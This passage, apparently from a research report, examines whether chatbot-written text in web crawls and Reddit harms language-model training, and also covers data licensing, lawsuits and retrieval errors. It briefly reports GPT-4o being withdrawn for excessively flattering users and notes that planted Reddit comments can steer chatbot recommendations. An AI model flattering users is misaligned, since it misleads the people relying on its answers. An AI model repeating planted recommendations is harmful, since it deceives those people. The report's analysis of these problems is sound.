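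Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in the released FineWeb corpus and found only one page from this site. They did not train any models on such text, and one page in that many is unlikely to affect a model's general ability. The result is more important as evidence about the filters, which check a page's form but not whether it is true or makes sense. A chatbot's answer on Reddit is far more coherent than this site's pages, so the same filters are even less likely to reject it.

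### Whether newer crawls train worse models

If machine-written text were ruining the web as training data, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on older ones. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, made this comparison in 2024 while building FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb as a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

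The researchers trained 192 models, two on each snapshot. They filtered each snapshot, removed duplicates, and drew 27 billion tokens at random to train each 1.8-billion-parameter model. For each snapshot, they averaged both models' benchmark scores from three points near the end of training. Some snapshots produced far worse scores than others, and the last few were among the good ones.

Hugging Face researchers counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", to see whether the newest crawls contained more chatbot text. Their frequency was roughly constant until the spring of 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic data did not seem to "drastically harm" the newest crawls and might have improved them, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

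That is a fair reading, but the test was not very sensitive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 10% of English pages in early 2024 were written or edited by machine. Even if those pages had been useless, a model would have had about 24 billion useful tokens instead of 27 billion, which would barely change its scores. The experiment could have detected harmful text, but not text that was merely useless. The share of such pages has roughly tripled since then.

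The phrase count is also a crude measure of chatbot text, because people write "delve" too and most chatbot text contains none of the seven phrases. The count is good evidence that chatbot text was increasing, but not of how much there was.

Crawls also differ in many other ways, which is a more serious difficulty. Thomas and colleagues found that web text had been changing steadily since 2013, long before chatbots. Pages became longer, and the mix of subjects shifted. In 2017 Common Crawl started visiting many more sites, and the number of sites in FineWeb-Edu doubled. Any of these changes could make a newer crawl better for training models and so hide some damage from machine-written text.

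Thomas and colleagues also trained a 411-million-parameter model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. The models did best on text from nearby years, and did worse on text from later years than on text from earlier ones. A crawl's score therefore depends partly on when the test was written. A crawl made after a benchmark appeared may also contain its questions and pages that discuss them. Hugging Face investigated such leakage and changes in which sites each crawl covered, but could not explain the differences between crawls.

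Even the way developers remove duplicates can make a crawl look bad. At first, the FineWeb team removed any page that also appeared in a more recent crawl. This eliminated about 90% of one crawl from 2013, and models trained on the remaining 10% did worse than models trained on the pages it had removed. The team then switched to removing duplicates only within each crawl. If the team had compared crawls before this change, the old web would have seemed much worse than it was.

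Thomas and colleagues found that models trained only on the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's text better than models trained on all earlier years. This suggests that recent text is still valuable despite the contamination. But the next year's text is partly machine-written too, and a model that has learned to imitate chatbots will predict it more easily, so lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Models trained only on recent text also did better in tests on biomedical papers, where chatbot text is probably less common, but they had no clear advantage on papers from other sciences.

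### Removing the machine-written text

Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo ran a more direct test by pretraining models on three versions of a FineWeb dataset: one that included text that appeared machine-written, one with that text removed, and one with some of the human text removed instead. They report that machine-written text "seems to deteriorate" a model's abilities and that a model trained on less text, all of it human, does better.

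This is the closest thing to evidence that accidental contamination of a real crawl harms models. But only the abstract seems to be available, and it does not give the size of the models, the amount of text, the tests or the size of the difference. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the effect would matter in practice or is larger than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

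The detector came from UncovAI, which has an interest in showing that detection is useful. Filtering with any detector that tends to flag templated or repetitive pages, as Open Pangram does, also removes a lot of poor human text, and the models might improve for that reason alone. A simple check would be to apply the detector to a crawl from before 2022. Nearly everything it flagged there would be human-written, so if removing those pages helped just as much, machine-written text would not be the explanation.

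Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give another reason for caution about "less but better" text. They compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The filtered text was better in short training runs, but the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained on the data many times. Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

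The sample had only 670 million tokens, and the strictest filter left about 14 million. Such a small sample favors keeping everything, because models trained on the filtered versions soon run out of new text to learn from. The advantage of keeping everything persisted in samples of up to 10 billion tokens, though the researchers tested only one filter on the larger samples. They predict that the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens might become better than its filtered version with about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly 700 times what a model with a trillion parameters would need to go through the archive once. Most developers therefore still have good reason to filter for now.

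The result is also weak evidence about chatbot-written text, because all of the text was from before 2023. Mohri and colleagues note that false text that looks identical to good text could still be harmful, and that they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A model can learn to treat scrambled words as a separate kind of text and ignore their order, but it has no similar way to recognize a fluent Reddit post that praises a product its author has never used. Newer crawls may contain much more of this kind of text.

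### The missing experiment on Reddit

No one seems to have published a similar test for Reddit, although most of what it would require already exists. *TiC-LM* (2025) shows how to divide a corpus by date. It splits Common Crawl into 114 monthly sets, from May 2013 to July 2024, and processes each without using information from later months. For that reason, it omits DataComp-LM's final quality classifier, which was trained on pages from all dates. Reddit's archives would be easier to divide because their posts are dated.

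The experiment would start with equal amounts of text from several years, for example 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026. The samples should match in subreddits, post length and the proportion of comments to submissions. Otherwise, a difference between years might reflect the growth of one subreddit. For each year, researchers would train one set of models on the full sample and another on a copy in which unflagged posts of the same kind replaced those a detector flagged.

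The years before ChatGPT would show what the detector does to human text. Let $S$ be a model's average test score. The effect of the machine-written posts in 2026 is then approximately

$$E = \left(S_{2026}^{\text{cleaned}} - S_{2026}^{\text{full}}\right) - \left(S_{2019}^{\text{cleaned}} - S_{2019}^{\text{full}}\right)$$

If cleaning raised the score by 0.8 points in 2026 and by 0.5 points in 2019, only 0.3 points of the 2026 improvement would be due to removing machine-written text. For a fair comparison, the researchers should replace the same share of posts in both years, which would require a lower detection threshold for 2019.

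Comparing the cleaned samples with each other would separately test whether human posts have become less useful. People may have stopped posting about some subjects, or moderators may have driven away some writers. If models trained on the cleaned 2026 posts did as badly as those trained on the full 2026 sample, and both did worse than models trained on 2019 posts, bots would not be the main problem, unless the detector had missed most of them.

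The choice of tests would matter as much as the choice of posts. Measuring perplexity on new Reddit text would favor models that imitate chatbots, so the researchers would need test text that people had certainly written, from more than one period. They should also test rare facts and little-known products, because the theory and the evidence of planted marketing suggest damage would appear there first, and an average score on school-exam questions could easily miss it.

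The cost would be manageable, and a recent year of Reddit could probably supply enough text. Thomas and colleagues trained each of their yearly models on 8.2 billion tokens, and Dolma's filtered Reddit text came to 89 billion. The main difficulty is that the expected effect is small. With about 7% of the words machine-written, the difference might be smaller than the variation between identical training runs, so each model would need to be trained several times. Researchers could also add samples in which a quarter or half of the text came from flagged posts. If even those models did no worse, the present level of contamination would be very unlikely to matter. However, posts that the detector missed would remain in both the full and the cleaned samples.

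## What deployed models and data buyers show

AI companies could run the missing Reddit experiment on their own data, and some may have done so privately. Outsiders must rely on the models that companies release, what they disclose about training data, and what they pay for it. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test. It can rule out a large overall collapse in model quality, but it can't measure a small decline.

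### What rising capabilities rule out

Language models improved while the web was filling with machine-written text. The best model fixed about 2% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench when researchers released the test in October 2023. By late 2025, the best models fixed more than three-quarters of the bugs in a checked subset. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of Common Crawl pages written or edited by a language model rose from about 2% in February 2023 to 24% in August 2026.

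More computing power could not have hidden a collapse like those in the most severe repeated-training experiments. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula that splits a model's loss into parts due to limited size, limited data and an irreducible remainder. For their own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, limited size added about 0.08 to the loss and limited data about 0.16. Infinite size and unlimited text would therefore have lowered the loss by only about 0.25. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced all the old text in each round, the loss rose by 0.5 to 0.7 by the fourth model. Their models were tiny and trained on children's stories, so the comparison is rough, but damage of that size would be obvious in any chatbot.

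A smaller cost would be easy to hide. Suppose that a third of a developer's tokens were machine-written and completely useless. With the DeepMind estimate of $\beta = 0.28$, the part of the loss due to limited data would grow by a factor of

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{-0.28} \approx 1.12$$

which adds about 0.02 to the loss. The developer could cancel this by training on 50% more text of the same mixed quality. If the computing power for the largest training runs quadruples each year, that extra training uses up less than four months of growth. The calculation assumes that more text is available and that the bad text is useless, not misleading.

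Better filters, designed synthetic data and reinforcement learning could also hide damage from worse web text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software, and it needs little new web text. Many of the best-known benchmarks test those same subjects. A model could therefore get much better at programming while getting slightly worse at knowing which cheap bicycle pump breaks after a month. Rising benchmark scores are weakest as evidence about obscure facts and product opinions, where damage is most likely. A good new model doesn't prove that new text is harmless either, because its developer may have relied on older archives.

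Complaints that a chatbot has got worse are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had started flattering users excessively. Users had seen a real decline, but OpenAI blamed it partly on a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and did not cite scraped posts as a cause.

### Models that gave a rival's name

Some released models show more direct traces of other models' text. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request, saying it would violate OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that the company had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. That month, users found that Google's Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, sometimes claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

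Accidental scraping is only one possible reason a model might give a rival's name as its own. Its developer may have deliberately trained it on the rival's answers, a practice called distillation. A small team could also copy the name unintentionally, because many public fine-tuning datasets consist of answers from OpenAI's models. A model may also call itself ChatGPT because that is the assistant people write about most, and many of the texts it learns this from are human-written, such as news stories and posts that quote ChatGPT to mock it. Or an app may send a user's question to a different model from the one it advertises.

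The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and the model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The next month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text deliberately. Either distillation or those web pages could lead the model to call itself ChatGPT, so the wrong name alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

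A wrong name is also almost no help in estimating how much machine-written text a model was trained on. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT and ten in which an assistant calls itself by the new model's name. A model that followed those frequencies would call itself ChatGPT 99% of the time. Yet at ten tokens each, the 1,000 sentences would make up a billionth of a corpus of ten trillion tokens. The developer can correct the name with a little fine-tuning, which leaves any other effects of the contamination in place, so a model that gives its name correctly may still have trained on a great deal of chatbot text.

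### Shared stock phrases

Chatbots from different companies also write alike. In 2025, researchers led by Liwei Jiang asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

If companies train on one another's output, accidentally or on purpose, their models should become more similar. But the models would be similar anyway, because they learn from many of the same books and web pages, which compared time to a river long before chatbots existed. Developers also fine-tune their models to please human raters, who may prefer the same polite, balanced style everywhere. Choosing probable words reduces the differences further.

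The standard chatbot vocabulary stayed rare on Reddit in Sun and colleagues' word count, so a model that learned those words from scraped text probably got most of them elsewhere.

Developers could test the scraping explanation by comparing two pretrained models before any fine-tuning, one trained on text up to 2021 and the other on text up to 2025. If both models produced a phrase equally often, scraped chatbot text would not explain it. If the newer model produced it much more often, scraped chatbot text would be a good candidate, although people may also have started using the phrase themselves.

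### What developers disclose about their data

The most useful disclosures come from developers that release their data. *Olmo 3*, for example, describes its sources, filters and use of synthetic questions, and gives the cutoff date for its web text. Researchers can run a detector on such a corpus, as Thomas and colleagues did with two others.

Technical reports from companies that release a model but not its data are less informative. The 2025 report on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a total of 36 trillion tokens and describes labeling more than 30 trillion of them for qualities such as subject and educational value. It also describes using earlier Qwen models to write synthetic textbooks, questions and code. The report on Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, describes using a model to rephrase factual text so that it could be used in training repeatedly without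 repeating the same wording. Both reports cover machine-written text that the developers included on purpose, but neither estimates how much was included by accident.

The largest American companies reveal even less. Anthropic's 2025 document on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists public web text up to March 2025, licensed data, contractors' work, material from users who agreed to share it, and synthetic data. It mentions deduplication and classification, but doesn't say how much text either removed. OpenAI's 2025 document on GPT-5 refers to "rigorous filtering" without describing the filters or giving the size of the corpus.

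A developer could answer the main questions by publishing a short table showing how much of its training text comes from each year, how much comes from Reddit, and what share a detector flags as machine-written before and after filtering. It would also help to know whether the company uses licensed posts in pretraining, in fine-tuning or only to answer questions. Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy, including competition and lawsuits, so their silence is not evidence that they have found a problem. They may also be filtering out machine-written posts very well without outsiders knowing.

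European law only partly fills this gap. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the websites that supplied the most text and information about synthetic data, but not an estimate of accidental contamination.

### What Reddit earns from licences

Buyers' willingness to pay for Reddit posts doesn't necessarily show that the posts are still good training data, though Reddit encourages that idea. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data* reports Steve Huffman's claim that language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit, whose content he calls "modern oil". The claim has some historical support, since Reddit-linked pages supplied 22% of GPT-3's training examples. But Huffman also based it on how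 often chatbots cite Reddit, which is evidence about retrieval, not training, and his company is trying to sell the data.

Reddit announced a licence with Google worth $60 million a year in February 2024, and a similar agreement with OpenAI a few months later. CJR estimates that the OpenAI deal is worth about $70 million a year. Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $847 million of the company's $895 million in revenue, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

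Reddit reports the remaining $48 million as "other revenue", which includes Premium subscriptions as well as data licensing, so not all of it comes from AI companies (PPC Land, *reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in q3*). Licensing is the main part, according to PPC Land's *reddit hits 726m revenue as ai powered ads drive 70 growth*. The annual figures below come from edgar.tools' *3. Revenue* (2026), which is a copy of Reddit's accounts, and the quarterly figures come from Rijo.

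| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Other revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,203 million | 6.4% |
| July to September 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

At the end of 2025, Reddit expected to record $118.9 million in revenue in 2026 from existing long-term contracts, mainly content licences. If Reddit recorded that evenly, at just under $30 million a quarter, about $18 million of the $48 million came from other sources, such as subscriptions, short contracts, extra fees or agreements made during 2026.

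The amount already under contract falls to $24.8 million for 2027, which suggests that the main licences expire in late 2026 or early 2027. The Stochastic Parrot's *If Reddit Is the Gas of the AI Industry* (2026) reports that two partners account for substantially all the value of Reddit's licensing contracts, and that Reddit has warned investors renewals may be on worse terms. A language model wrote that article, so its account of the filing may be inaccurate, but it fits the figures.

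### Renewal and pricing by use

Reddit had not announced a renewal with either company by the end of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Reddit was considering whether to renew the Google licence and had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI, according to 金融界's *AI侵蚀媒体流量！Reddit评估6000万谷歌合作协议，路透社拟屏蔽爬虫* (2026), an AI-written summary in Chinese. The summary attributes this to people increasingly reading AI answers instead of visiting Reddit. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* also describes a dispute between Reddit and Google, and a decline in visitors from Google.

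Reddit's shares fell 21% on July 31, 2026, after the company reported quarterly results without announcing the new AI licences investors had hoped for. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that talks were continuing and that, besides fees, Reddit wanted chatbots to credit it and send users to its site. The lack of new deals could mean that buyers doubt the quality of new posts, but it could equally mean that Reddit is asking for a lot or that buyers already have enough of the archive.

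Reddit has also suggested usage-based pricing, under which it would earn more as its posts become more important to AI answers. The fee would reflect how often a chatbot draws on Reddit when it answers, not how much a model learns from Reddit in training. Planted product recommendations that a chatbot cited would count toward the fee just like honest ones, unless the contract excluded them.

*Authentic Human Conversation™*, an opinion column by the consultant Pedro Dias (reprinted by Search Engine Journal in 2026), argues that the licences give Reddit a financial reason to tolerate spam and its customers a reason not to ask about it. Reddit does have that incentive, but it earns far more from advertising than from licensing, and advertisers want human readers. Dias also calls the product "mostly bots", which no large detector survey supports. The column's figures of 60%, 67% and 53% for moderators'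 complaints match nine, ten and eight people out of 15. They probably come from the 15 interviews by Lloyd and colleagues, who chose moderators of communities that restricted AI content.

### Why the price doesn't measure quality

A licence buys several things. Google gets new posts in real time, which help it answer questions about last week's software update even if it never trains a model on them. Both buyers get permission to use the posts, which matters because Reddit is suing companies that don't have it. They may also want a complete, well-organized copy of older threads, which machine-written posts have not affected. The agreements also involve other business between the companies. For example, Google's Gemini model powers Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool.

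If new training text accounted for a tenth of a licence's value to the buyer and bots made that text half as useful, the licence would lose only 5% of its value, which would be hard to see in a negotiated price. The original fees are even less informative about today's posts because the companies agreed on them in 2024, when detector surveys estimated that around 1% to 2.5% of long comments were machine-written.

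Google's $60 million fee also has little to do with individual posts. Users added more than 4.2 billion items to Reddit in 2025, so the fee is at most 1.4 cents per item, less than the two cents that one seller charges for a fake upvote. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether buyers get labels or discounts for suspected machine-written posts. Huffman has said the agreements include "guard rails" on how buyers use the data, but those protect Reddit and its users rather than the buyers.

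### What the lawsuits show

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its posts without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company made more than 100,000 automated visits to the site after claiming to have stopped them. Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), Judge Trina Thompson rejected that attempt in September 2026 and found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement.

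Reddit's other suit, in federal court in New York, is against the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, including SerpApi. Reddit alleges that they took its posts from Google's search results. SerpApi's chief executive says anyone can see those results for free. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) report that a judge let most of the case proceed in the summer of 2026. The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

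If the allegations are right, these companies found Reddit text useful enough to take against Reddit's wishes. But they could have wanted old posts or new ones, for training or for search. The lawsuits also give other developers a reason to buy a licence even if they think new posts are poor, because it may cost less than years in court.

Reddit is making unlicensed copying harder. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the site planned to start testing a mode in the last quarter of 2026 that shows posts only to logged-in users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the homepage will stay open to everyone. If Reddit adopts this mode widely, ordinary web crawls will contain fewer new Reddit posts, so models trained without a licence would see less of what both bots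 and people write there.

### Bad answers from retrieval

The best-known bad answer from Reddit came in May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice matched a joke that a Reddit user had posted about 11 years earlier. CJR attributes the answer to Reddit's prominence in training data, but retrieval is the more likely cause because AI Overviews compose answers from pages that Google's search finds. The system treated a person's joke as advice, so removing every machine-written post from Reddit would not have prevented the error.

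Planted posts can exploit the same weakness. In 2026, researchers at Cornell Tech found that a short planted comment can change what a chatbot recommends. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the answer, but it does not mean the model itself is damaged.

Retrieval can also change much faster than training. The Stochastic Parrot cites measurements by the marketing software company Semrush in which Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from nearly 60% in early August 2025 to around 10% by mid-September. Reddit's archive cannot have lost most of its value in six weeks. A change in how ChatGPT searched or chose its sources explains the drop much better, so citation counts are a poor measure of what a model learned from Reddit.

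A user who gets a strange answer can roughly check where it came from by asking the same model again with web search turned off. If the mistake disappears, a retrieved page probably caused it. If it remains after several attempts, the model may have learned it in training, though it may also have made it up. If an older model whose training data ended before ChatGPT's release gives the same wrong answer with search turned off, chatbot posts can't be the cause.
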